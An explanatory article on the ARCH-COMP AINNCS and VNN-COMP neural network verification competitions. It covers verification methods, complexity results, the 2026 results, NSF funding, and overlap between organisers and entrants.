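# NSF-funded cyber-physical systems researchers and the ARCH-COMP and VNN-COMP verification competitions

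## What do ARCH-COMP and VNN-COMP ask a tool to prove?

ARCH-COMP and VNN-COMP are yearly competitions for software that tries to prove that a system cannot misbehave. ARCH-COMP takes place at a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. It covers cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes that software monitors and controls, such as a car with adaptive cruise control. One of its categories, AINNCS (artificial intelligence and neural network control systems), covers systems that a neural network controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools attempted the category's twelve control problems in 2026. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, covers neural networks on their own. It has run every year since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition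 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools in the latest edition.

Both competitions are about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every allowed input or starting state. Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a neural network can behave well on all of those and badly on an input very close to one of them.

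### Properties and verdicts

A property has two halves. The pre-condition φ describes the inputs under consideration, and the post-condition ψ describes the outputs that are acceptable. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the task for a network N as

∀x : x ⊨ φ ⇒ N(x) ⊨ ψ,

which reads: whenever an input x satisfies φ, the output N(x) satisfies ψ. The tool has to prove this or produce a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks it. In VNN-COMP one network, one property and one time limit make an instance, and a set of related instances makes a benchmark. In AINNCS a benchmark is a control problem with one or more instances.

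A tool can return a verdict of proved, violated or unknown. VNN-COMP uses "unsat" for proved and "sat" for violated, which are easy to mix up. The tool looks for an input that satisfies the description of a counterexample, so "unsat" means no such input exists and the property holds.

Falsification is the search for a counterexample. A single counterexample disproves the property, but a failed search proves nothing, however long it ran. SobolBox, a 2026 VNN-COMP entrant, samples inputs, pushes the best samples towards the extremes of the output, and returns "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, because the worst input may lie between the samples, and the tool's own description acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound. A sound tool never declares a false property proved. It works with ranges that contain every possible output but may be too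 wide, so it sometimes returns "unknown" for a true property.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x anywhere in [−1, 1].

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The property, y ≤ 1.5, is true because one term is always zero and the other is |x|, so y equals |x| and never exceeds 1.

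Software has to bound the output mechanically, usually by bound propagation, in which the tool passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 2].

This interval is an over-approximation, which means it contains every value that y can take and some that it cannot. Its upper end is above 1.5, so the tool cannot prove the property. It cannot report a violation either, because nothing shows that an output above 1.5 ever occurs. That would take x = 1 in the first term and x = −1 in the second at the same time. The verdict at this point is "unknown".

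The tool can then split the input at 0. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover all the inputs and y stays below 1.5 in both, which proves the property.

The general procedure is branch and bound. The tool bounds the output over a region, drops the region if the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise splits it and bounds the pieces. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports that input. If the property had been y ≤ 0.5, splitting would never have proved it, and testing x = 1 would have ended the search at once. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods are special cases of this procedure.

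A tool can split the input range, as above, or it can pick one ReLU inside the network and handle negative and non-negative inputs to that ReLU as separate cases. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes this second kind of split. Both splits fall at x = 0 in the small example, but they are very different when the inputs are thousands of pixels. PyRAT, another VNN-COMP entrant, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

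Tools also differ in how they compute bounds. Agate, a newcomer in 2026, used plain intervals with input splitting, much as in the calculation above. A tighter method, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum, without any splitting.

### Why exact answers are expensive

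Better bounds do not always remove the need to split. As *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) puts it, interval arithmetic and CROWN are both incomplete: used alone, they leave some questions undecided. A slightly larger version of the same network shows how. Give it three inputs between 0 and 1, and let it compute

y = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|,

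building each difference from two ReLUs as before. Each difference can reach 1 by itself, so the straight-line bounds add up to 3. But three numbers between 0 and 1 cannot all lie a full unit apart, and the true maximum is 2. To prove y ≤ 2.5, a tool that relies on these bounds has to split on which input of each pair is the larger. Six cases settle it, one for each ordering of the inputs.

The same construction works for any number of inputs and any choice of pairs. If each input is a dot and each pair is a line between two dots, the largest possible output is the largest number of lines that can cross between two groups when the dots are split in two. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives this encoding. Finding the split with the most crossing lines is called MaxCut, a standard problem in computer science that no known method solves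 quickly in every case.

The brute-force approach is to fix each ReLU as active or inactive and solve the linear problem that remains. Each problem is easy to solve, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) discusses a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations per network, although many of them can never occur.

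Deciding whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if the number of steps needed to check a proposed solution grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verification algorithm of the same name, gave a proof of this result for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in that proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

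Their repair reuses the worked example, shifted by a half. The expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring it to be zero forces a continuous input to act as a true-or-false variable. Such variables can be used to build any formula in 3-SAT, the textbook NP-complete problem, so a method that verified every ReLU network quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction needs only one hidden layer and one output. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this kind, SAT ReLU, which encodes 100 random formulas with known answers as networks.

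Unless P equals NP, no exact method can be fast on every instance. Whether P equals NP was still publicly an open question in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote about what an AI solution would put at risk in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. The running time also depends heavily on the shape of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers networks with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. Going through all the linear pieces of such a network takes on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, and under a common assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, no method does essentially better in the worst case. For a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, that is on the order of 10¹⁰ steps with five inputs and 10²⁰ with ten.

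The hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian proves, again under a standard assumption, that no exact method is fast on average for every starting network, even with small random noise added to every weight. But the theorem lets an adversary choose the starting network, so it doesn't establish how hard ordinary trained networks are to verify.

The difficulty seems milder in practice. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the 2026 VNN-COMP benchmarks, ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out. Timeouts would probably be more common on other classifiers, because these were trained to be certifiable.

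Of the two definite verdicts, a counterexample is also easier for an outsider to check than a proof. A counterexample is a single input, and anyone can run the network on it. A proof has to cover all inputs, and no known format keeps such proofs short in every case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying a property is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

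### From one evaluation to five seconds of driving

Everything so far has been open loop, meaning that each property concerns a single evaluation that turns an input into an output. The standard example in VNN-COMP is image robustness. Given an image that the network labels correctly, the tool must determine whether the label stays the same for every image made by changing each pixel value by at most ε. In one benchmark, each image consists of 3,072 numbers and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

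The AINNCS question is closed loop. A car follows another car, the one in front brakes, and a network sets the acceleration of the car behind. Does that car keep a safe distance for five seconds? The network runs every tenth of a second, so fifty times in all, and each output changes the speeds and distances that make up its next input. Sasaki and colleagues write such systems as

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)),

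where x is the state of the physical system, u is the network's output, and f gives the rate at which the state changes.

Some control problems combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and a mathematical model that includes both is called a hybrid system. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes continuously while the heater switches on and off. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in AINNCS, has a similar structure, although its model advances in one-second steps. At each step, a network picks one of nine advisories to the pilot, such as "do not climb". The choice affects the aircraft's acceleration and determines which of nine networks runs next.

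Closed-loop verification centers on the reachable set, which contains all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states within a given time. Tools can seldom compute this set exactly, so they compute an enclosure, a set that contains it. They bound the network's output over the current set of states, use those bounds to enclose the motion until the network next runs, and repeat from the resulting set. If the enclosure never touches an unsafe state, the system is safe. For properties that require the system to reach a goal, the enclosure must end up entirely inside the goal.

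Overestimates compound because each step starts from the range computed in the previous one. Suppose a state x starts in [−1, 1] and a controller moves it halfway to zero at each step, so its true range halves every time. Plain interval arithmetic puts the correction −x/2 in [−0.5, 0.5], adds that to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After fifty steps the computed interval extends past 600 million in both directions, although the true state is almost zero. As in the worked example, the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same x. AINNCS tools counter this with more expressive descriptions of sets. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial descriptions of the physical motion.

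A tool can still be too imprecise to decide whether a property holds. On a 2026 benchmark with a four-rotor drone, JuliaReach returned "unknown", although the controller appeared correct in simulations and two other tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved the property. Ordinary simulations are also inexact, so when a simulated run violates the property, CORA rigorously encloses that run before it reports a violation.

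### What each competition is for

VNN-COMP scores and ranks its tools. The first edition, in 2020, was a friendly competition with no winner, as Brix and colleagues recount, but later editions have had an official first place, and the VNN-COMP website invites sponsors to support cash prizes. Sasaki and colleagues state that AINNCS aims "not to rank the results" but to present the range of existing solutions. One reason is that the choice of benchmarks was a compromise that may suit some tools better than others. Another is that one entrant, immrax, assumes a network that reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its verdicts concern a slightly different system. Counting verified instances in the AINNCS tables to find a winner would therefore produce a ranking that the participants chose not to make.

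## Who organises and enters the competitions, and what does the NSF pay for?

The ARCH workshop first met in Berlin in April 2014 and has met every year since. Goran Frehse and Matthias Althoff edited its proceedings in 2019, and again in 2026 with Luca Geretti. The workshop's competition first included the AINNCS category in 2019. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, who co-founded the category, is still one of its report's lead authors, along with his Vanderbilt colleagues Samuel Sasaki and Ben Wooding.

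Johnson also co-founded VNN-COMP. He and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University appear most consistently as authors on its reports, from the second edition to the seventh. Both worked on cyber-physical systems before neural networks. According to his CV, Johnson spent the summers of 2014 and 2015 at an Air Force laboratory, working with Bak and others on verifying hybrid systems. The 2026 report has nine authors from Germany, France, Britain and the United States, led by Tobias Ladner of the Technical University of Munich and Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University.

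Most entrants are university groups. Eleven teams submitted the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026, with Vanderbilt and Stony Brook entering two each. The exceptions are David Shriver, who entered Agate without an affiliation, and the PyRAT team, which comes mainly from the French research institute CEA List. Two groups entered both competitions in 2026. The Munich group entered CORA in both, and Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois entered α,β-CROWN in VNN-COMP and CROWN-Reach in AINNCS. The other two AINNCS tools were immrax, from Georgia Tech, and JuliaReach, from researchers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark.

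### The NSF awards

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency that funds research, mostly at universities. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge five NSF grants in the 2026 VNN-COMP report, and Brix and colleagues acknowledge four in their account of the first three editions. Both give only the grant numbers, without holders or purposes. Two numbers appear in both lists, which leaves seven different grants. Four of them have a clear holder:

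| Award | Holder | Subject | Amount and dates | NSF programme or type | Acknowledged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2220401 | Johnson, with Ipek Oguz and Meiyi Ma (Vanderbilt) | Verifying generative networks for medical imaging | $750,000, October 2022 to September 2025 | Formal Methods in the Field | Both reports |
| 2220426 | Johnson, with Hoang-Dung Tran (Nebraska) | Improving the NNV verifier for industrial use | $100,000, October 2022 to March 2025 | Formal Methods in the Field | Both reports |
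| 2028001 | Johnson, with Joel Rosenfeld and Rushikesh Kamalapurkar | Identifying and verifying dynamical systems | $229,935, October 2020 to September 2024 | Energy, Power, Control, and Networks | 2020–2022 report |
| 2238133 | ThanhVu Nguyen (George Mason) | The NeuralSAT verifier | About $500,000, official in February 2023 | CAREER | 2026 report |

The figures for Johnson's three awards come from his CV. It doesn't give an award number for the dynamical-systems award, but Vanderbilt University lists 2028001 under his name and the subject matches.

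A fifth grant, 2220418, is probably Tran's half of the NNV project. NSF often splits a collaboration into one award per university, and papers on NNV and on StarV, a related verifier, acknowledge this grant. Tran has since moved to the University of Florida, where another NSF award of $341,006 supports work on StarV, according to OpenGrants, a site that republishes grant records. It is unclear who holds the remaining two grants, 1911017 and 2107035.

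Both of Johnson's 2022 awards were due to end before the 2026 competition opened. His CV still listed them as active in late October 2025, so NSF may have extended them. Researchers also commonly acknowledge a grant after the money has run out, so a grant number in an acknowledgement is weak evidence that NSF was paying for the work then.

Nguyen's award shows the effect this money can have. CAREER awards go to faculty early in their careers. George Mason University announced his under the number 2238133 and put its value at half a million dollars in *Boom crash* (2023). In *ThanhVu Nguyen’s Annotated NSF CAREER’23 Proposal*, Nguyen recalls that the proposal was his third and last attempt at a CAREER award and that neural network verification was a completely new direction for him. By 2026 he was an organiser of VNN-COMP and an entrant.

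### How much comes from the Cyber-Physical Systems programme?

NSF's Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) programme funds less of this work than the researchers' backgrounds would suggest. None of Johnson's three awards in the table came from it. Two came from Formal Methods in the Field, which supports formal verification in particular application areas, and the third came from an engineering programme. NSF makes CAREER awards through many of its programmes, and Nguyen's concerns neural networks in general, with no physical system in its title.

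Johnson did hold an award from the CPS programme from 2015 to 2017, before either competition on neural networks existed. It was worth $174,634 and funded work on safe upgrades to cyber-physical systems.

Bak's CAREER award, number 2237229, is closer to the subject of AINNCS. *CAREER* (Bak, 2024), a poster about the project, says that it began in August 2023 and aims to make verification practical for neural network control systems with few inputs. The method rounds the inputs to a finite set of values, runs the network on those values in batches, and combines the results with reachability analysis of the physical system. The project has already found unsafe closed-loop runs in a network for aircraft collision avoidance. The award's subject and the poster both suggest that the money came from the CPS programme, but neither VNN-COMP report acknowledges the award.

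Among the entrants, Yasser Shoukry of the University of California, Irvine, has a similar award, which he presented at the CPS programme's 2021 meeting of grant-holders. *CAREER Decision Procedures for High Assurance AI Controlled Cyber Physical Systems* (Shoukry, 2021) covers training a provably correct controller and verifying a network on its own. For the second problem, it presents a tool called PEREGRiNN, which entered VNN-COMP in 2020 and 2022. This is the most direct link between what looks like CPS funding and a competition entry.

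The words "cyber-physical" in an award's title don't reliably show which NSF programme funded it. Two of Johnson's older awards, worth $498,437 and $248,473, were for testing the software that engineers use to design cyber-physical systems, but both came from the computer science programme Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF). Kansas State University, which entered VNN-COMP in 2022, held an NSF award from 2020 to 2024 for verifying cyber-physical systems controlled by neural networks. CPS-VO's *SHF* page lists it among cyber-physical projects, but its title identifies it as another SHF award.

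The Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization (CPS-VO) is a website for researchers in the field. It keeps project pages and the posters that grant-holders bring to the CPS programme's meetings, and Vanderbilt University lists a project of that name led by Jonathan Sprinkle. Anyone may register on the site, which also hosts the ARCH website and the forum where AINNCS participants choose their benchmarks. NSF has also paid for verification work on the site, through a Formal Methods in the Field award of $98,311 that Johnson and Rosenfeld held from 2019 to 2021. So AINNCS depends in a small way on a site that serves NSF's grant-holders, even in years when the AINNCS report acknowledges no NSF grant.

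### Paying for researchers and paying for a competition

NSF funds research projects, and the competitions benefit because people on those projects spend time on them. The clearest case is the medical imaging award, which funds research on proving that networks which outline structures in medical scans, such as multiple sclerosis lesions in MRI, withstand changes to the image. *FMitF*, a slide by Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) for an NSF meeting, lists co-organising VNN-COMP, tutorials on NNV and undergraduate internships under "Broader Impact", the heading for benefits beyond the research itself.

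NSF sometimes pays for events directly. Johnson's CV includes a $50,000 NSF award for a workshop on safety and trust in AI systems, held in 2022 and 2023. His list of research grants includes no comparable award for VNN-COMP or AINNCS.

The direct cost of VNN-COMP is mostly rented computing. In 2022 the main machines cost around three dollars an hour from Amazon Web Services, and the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich paid for the teams' test runs. In 2026 two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing. MathWorks has some interest in the field because it sells MATLAB, which both CORA and NNV need.

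The time limits in the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours. If all thirteen tools had attempted everything and used all the time allowed, the final evaluation would have taken about 1,900 machine hours and cost roughly $6,000 or somewhat less at the 2022 price. Test runs add to that, and Ladner and colleagues describe the total financial cost as high. They published the evaluation platform in 2026, partly so that teams could test on their own servers. Still, the medical imaging award alone is more than a hundred times the estimated cost of the final evaluation. VNN-COMP probably depends mostly on the time of salaried researchers, which NSF helps to pay for.

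NSF shares that role with other funders, some of them larger. The 2026 reports of both competitions acknowledge the same grant from the German Research Foundation and the same contract from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Johnson's CV lists the DARPA project at $5.67 million over four years, with Gabor Karsai of Vanderbilt leading it and Johnson as one of several co-investigators. The VNN-COMP report also lists Air Force awards.

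Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge no NSF grant for AINNCS in 2026. Their other support came from a second German project, two Danish funders and the National Autonomous University of Mexico. But the NSF dynamical-systems award in the table also supported the 2021 AINNCS report.

### Organisers who also compete

The 2026 VNN-COMP report has nine authors, six of whom entered tools in that competition. Ladner is on the CORA team and Kaulen wrote SuperSimple. Bak worked on nnenum and Vibecheck, Johnson and Wooding on NNV and n2v, and Nguyen on NeuralSAT. A seventh author, Julien Girard-Satabin, works at CEA List, which develops PyRAT.

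Organisers could favour their own tools without falsifying anything, through the rules and the choice of benchmarks. Participants propose benchmarks and then vote on them, and a benchmark enters the main "regular" track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Organisers were involved in seven of the thirteen tools, or five of the eleven teams, which is nearly enough to decide a vote. There is no sign that they voted as a bloc, and 24 of the 30 scored benchmarks made the regular track anyway.

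How someone builds a benchmark matters too. Kaulen chose the 60 instances in his benchmark from his large trial of α,β-CROWN, according to how long the tool had taken on each. It had timed out on 18 of them. This is a sensible way to find hard problems, but it selects for one competitor's weak spots. α,β-CROWN still won, and Bak's Vibecheck came second. The winning team is entirely from Illinois, although the report's overview of tools also lists Kaulen's university among the organisations behind α,β-CROWN.

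The organisers have gradually added safeguards. In 2020 the teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors, and reported the results themselves. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool on rented machines of roughly equal cost. At first this required a lot of debugging with the teams, which an automated submission system replaced in 2022. The organisers also used to settle disagreements between tools by majority vote, but now a tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

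The benchmarks, results, scoring scripts and evaluation platform are public, so an outsider who suspects a mistake can recompute the scores. Rerunning the tools takes more effort because PyRAT is closed source, though free for academic research, and several others need commercial licences for MATLAB or Gurobi, an optimisation package. Making this material public makes it hard to misreport a run but does much less to prevent unfair benchmark selection. The main protection against that is that the discussion is public and rival teams take part in it.

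AINNCS has a milder version of the same overlap. Ladner, who built the server that runs all the tools on the same hardware, and Althoff, a co-editor of the proceedings, are both on the CORA team. The Vanderbilt group that leads the report entered no tool in 2026, although its tool NNV had competed in earlier rounds. The code and submitted results are also public, and because AINNCS doesn't rank the tools, an organiser has less to gain from choosing favourable benchmarks.

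## What has ARCH-COMP shown about systems steered by neural networks?

EasyChair's web page for the 2026 proceedings, *ARCH26*, lists reports from six ARCH-COMP categories. Only one, AINNCS, is devoted to neural network controllers.

Three of the others sort systems by how their state changes. In a system with piecewise constant dynamics, each quantity changes at a fixed rate until the system switches mode, like a tank that fills steadily until a valve closes. *Hybrid Systems with Piecewise Constant Dynamics and Bounded Model Checking* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) reports on four tools and eleven problems of this kind, two of them new.

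The tools scale furthest on systems with linear dynamics, where each rate of change is a weighted sum of the current values and inputs. *Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that CORA took about 20 minutes to bound the temperature inside a heated block modelled with 125,000 variables. Neither of the two tools solved the version with a million variables.

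Results for nonlinear dynamics depend much more on the tool. JuliaReach checked a pair of coupled oscillators in 0.4 seconds, while CORA took 571 seconds and had to split the starting set into 13 parts. But CORA was the only one of six tools that could handle a power grid recovering from a fault, as Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*.

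In the falsification category, tools run simulations to search for counterexamples. One task is to make a simulated car exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. Random testing failed in all ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded in all ten of its trials after about 31 simulations on average. CRLFal searched a narrower class of pedal movements, so the comparison isn't quite even.

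The sixth category, theorem proving, covers tools that build logical proofs, either automatically or with human guidance. One of them, KeYmaera X, also entered the nonlinear category. It proved in 0.2 seconds that the concentrations in a chemical reaction always add up to the same total, whatever the reaction rates. The tools that computed reachable sets took between 25 seconds and almost two hours to bound that total for particular rates. The 2025 round also had a category for systems with random behaviour (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*), but the 2026 proceedings don't include that category.

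### One control step at a time

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. The controller usually reads the plant's state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between (sample-and-hold). In each interval, the tool bounds the controller's output, then computes a region containing every state the plant could reach from the current set of states under any output within those bounds. It checks that region against the property.

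Part of the accumulated error comes from ignoring that two quantities depend on the same state, as in the earlier interval calculation for x − x/2. A tool can avoid this by writing x as a symbol α that ranges over [−1, 1]. The controlled state is then α − α/2 = α/2, and its computed range correctly halves at each step.

Curvature is harder to remove. Suppose a calculation needs x², where x lies within r of some centre c. Writing x = c + rα gives

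x² = c² + 2crα + r²α².

A tool that keeps only linear terms has to replace the last term with the interval [0, r²]. That interval has width r², so halving r cuts the error to a quarter.

This is why splitting the initial set can help so much. Take a toy system in which the controller halves the width w of the set at each step, while curvature adds an error of w²/2:

new width = w/2 + w²/2.

The set shrinks if w is below 1, but if w is above 1, the error grows faster than the controller can correct it. A set that starts 1.2 wide is more than 13,000 wide after eight steps. If the same set is split into two halves, each 0.6 wide, each half shrinks to about 0.012.

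Each additional variable that a tool splits multiplies the number of boxes it must analyze. Cutting each of four variables into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes, and doing the same for twelve variables gives a trillion. Tools therefore split only where it seems to help. For the four-rotor drone, CROWN-Reach cut three variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two, which made 1,024 boxes. It could process them in parallel because each box is a separate problem.

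### How the four tools describe sets

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor that varies between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these factors, so it can follow a curved set more closely. In the calculation above, it could keep r²α² unchanged.

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both describe the plant's motion with Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. CROWN-Reach uses the VNN-COMP entrant α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state, which it combines symbolically with the Taylor models. JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network, so it has to combine zonotopes with Taylor models.

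immrax works with intervals, or with polytopes, which are regions bounded by flat faces. It turns the bounds themselves into the variables of a larger system, and a single simulation of that system encloses all the motions of the original one. This is very fast.

### The cruise-control problem

In the cruise-control benchmark, the front car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the rear car between 10 and 11, so the initial gap is at least 79 metres. The required distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed, or about 52 metres at its initial speed of 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The front car then brakes at roughly 2 metres per second squared, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car for five seconds.

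CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the gap stays large enough in 3.2, 2.9 and 0.5 seconds, respectively. immrax took 0.12 seconds for its own version of the problem, in which the network reacts continuously.

The property is quite easy to satisfy. The front car starts at 32 metres per second or slightly more and covers about 139 metres while braking. If the rear car held its speed, it would cover 151 metres, and the gap would still be about 67 metres at the end. To violate the property, the network would have to make the rear car accelerate at about 0.9 metres per second squared throughout. So the proof rules out a serious malfunction, but it doesn't show that the network brakes well in an emergency.

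### Results in 2026

The table gives the verdicts and times that Sasaki and colleagues report for the twelve benchmarks. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating arm (3 instances) | 3 proved, 2–9 s | 3 proved, 3–7 s | 3 proved, 0.1–66 s | 2 proved, under 0.1 s |
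| Unicycle | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7 s | – |
| VerticalCAS (8 instances) | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | – |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4 s | violated, 0.03 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | violated, 6 s | violated, 1 s | violated, 0.4 s | – |
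| Airplane | violated, 7 s | violated, 6 s | violated, 2 s | – |
| Attitude control | proved, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 7 s | conflicting reports |
| Quadrotor (four-rotor drone) | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s | proved, 33 s |
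| CartPole | proved from a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown | – | – |

A "violated" result is a success for the tool, which has correctly found a faulty controller. The airplane has to keep its sideways position and its three angles between −1 and 1 for two seconds. When JuliaReach started it from the highest allowed value in every dimension, it drifted too far sideways within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. The double pendulum's "more robust" controller is the one that fails, but it also has to keep within tighter limits.

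At least one tool reached a definite verdict on 21 of the 23 benchmark instances. The exceptions are spacecraft docking and CartPole with its full initial set. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted one another. Separate teams wrote these tools, which use different methods, so the lack of contradictions is fairly good evidence that their verdicts are right.

Some of the proofs cover less than the original problem. In VerticalCAS, the aircraft must avoid a near-collision whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list. The tools checked only two fixed rules, in which the pilot always takes either the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the other at that moment. For three of the four initial climb rates, the second rule leads to a violation, so the original requirement fails too. For the fourth, both rules are safe, but a pilot who mixed the options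 might still come near to colliding.

Shrinking the initial set can also leave most of the original set unverified. CORA's proof for CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, uses 40% of the original range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after cutting six ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

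CartPole is difficult partly because its controller runs every 0.02 seconds. The property covers ten seconds, so a tool has to analyze 500 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor or the cruise control. By the end, the position and the pole's angle must also be within 0.001 of their targets.

In spacecraft docking, the permitted speed rises with the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this nonlinear property. The starting set probably makes the proof harder. At its corner nearest the target, the speed limit is about 0.403 and the fastest allowed start is 0.396, a margin of less than 2%. JuliaReach did prove the property when it halved the initial velocity ranges. CORA's reachable set also exploded, although simulated runs looked stable.

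The navigation benchmark suggests another way to make verification easier, which is to train the controller for it. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other, the robust one, was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the ordinary controller, but 2.3 seconds for the robust one. The robust controller was also easier for other tools to verify, which matters because the Munich group behind CORA developed this training method and it might have favored their own tool. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

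### Progress since 2019

In the first AINNCS round, three tools attempted five benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019). By 2024 there were five tools and twelve benchmarks, and some returning tools had become up to ten times faster (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, 2024).

Since then the category has changed little. The 2025 round had five tools and reused the 2024 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The 2026 round used the same benchmarks. Vanderbilt's tool NNV did not return, and the remaining four tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025.

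The main change in 2026 was that JuliaReach became faster. Its time on the harder double pendulum instance fell from 40 minutes to 14, and on one TORA instance from 232 seconds to 66. Its developers had rewritten the libraries for Taylor models, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old code. Some of the gain may therefore only restore speed that JuliaReach had before those updates.

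Keeping the benchmarks fixed makes results comparable from year to year, but with 21 of 23 instances settled, a better tool has little room to show improvement. The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and more complicated plants. Until the category includes them, its results can't show how well the tools would handle, for example, a controller that reads camera images.

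### Do the tools solve the same problem?

The reported times do not include the work experts did beforehand. The CORA team tuned the tool's parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's developers set its error tolerance at values from a billionth on the pendulums to 0.5 on spacecraft docking, and they chose how to split each initial set. For VerticalCAS, both teams wrote special algorithms because their tools do not support that kind of system.

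In the linear category, a server tests the tools on random problems that developers cannot see in advance, so they cannot tune their tools for each one. CORA completed these problems at every size up to 5,000 variables, while JuliaReach has no reported times above 100 variables. Althoff and colleagues consider this test the best available guide to performance in practice, since most users lack the time or knowledge to tune the algorithms. AINNCS has no comparable test, so its results show what the tools can do when their developers tune them.

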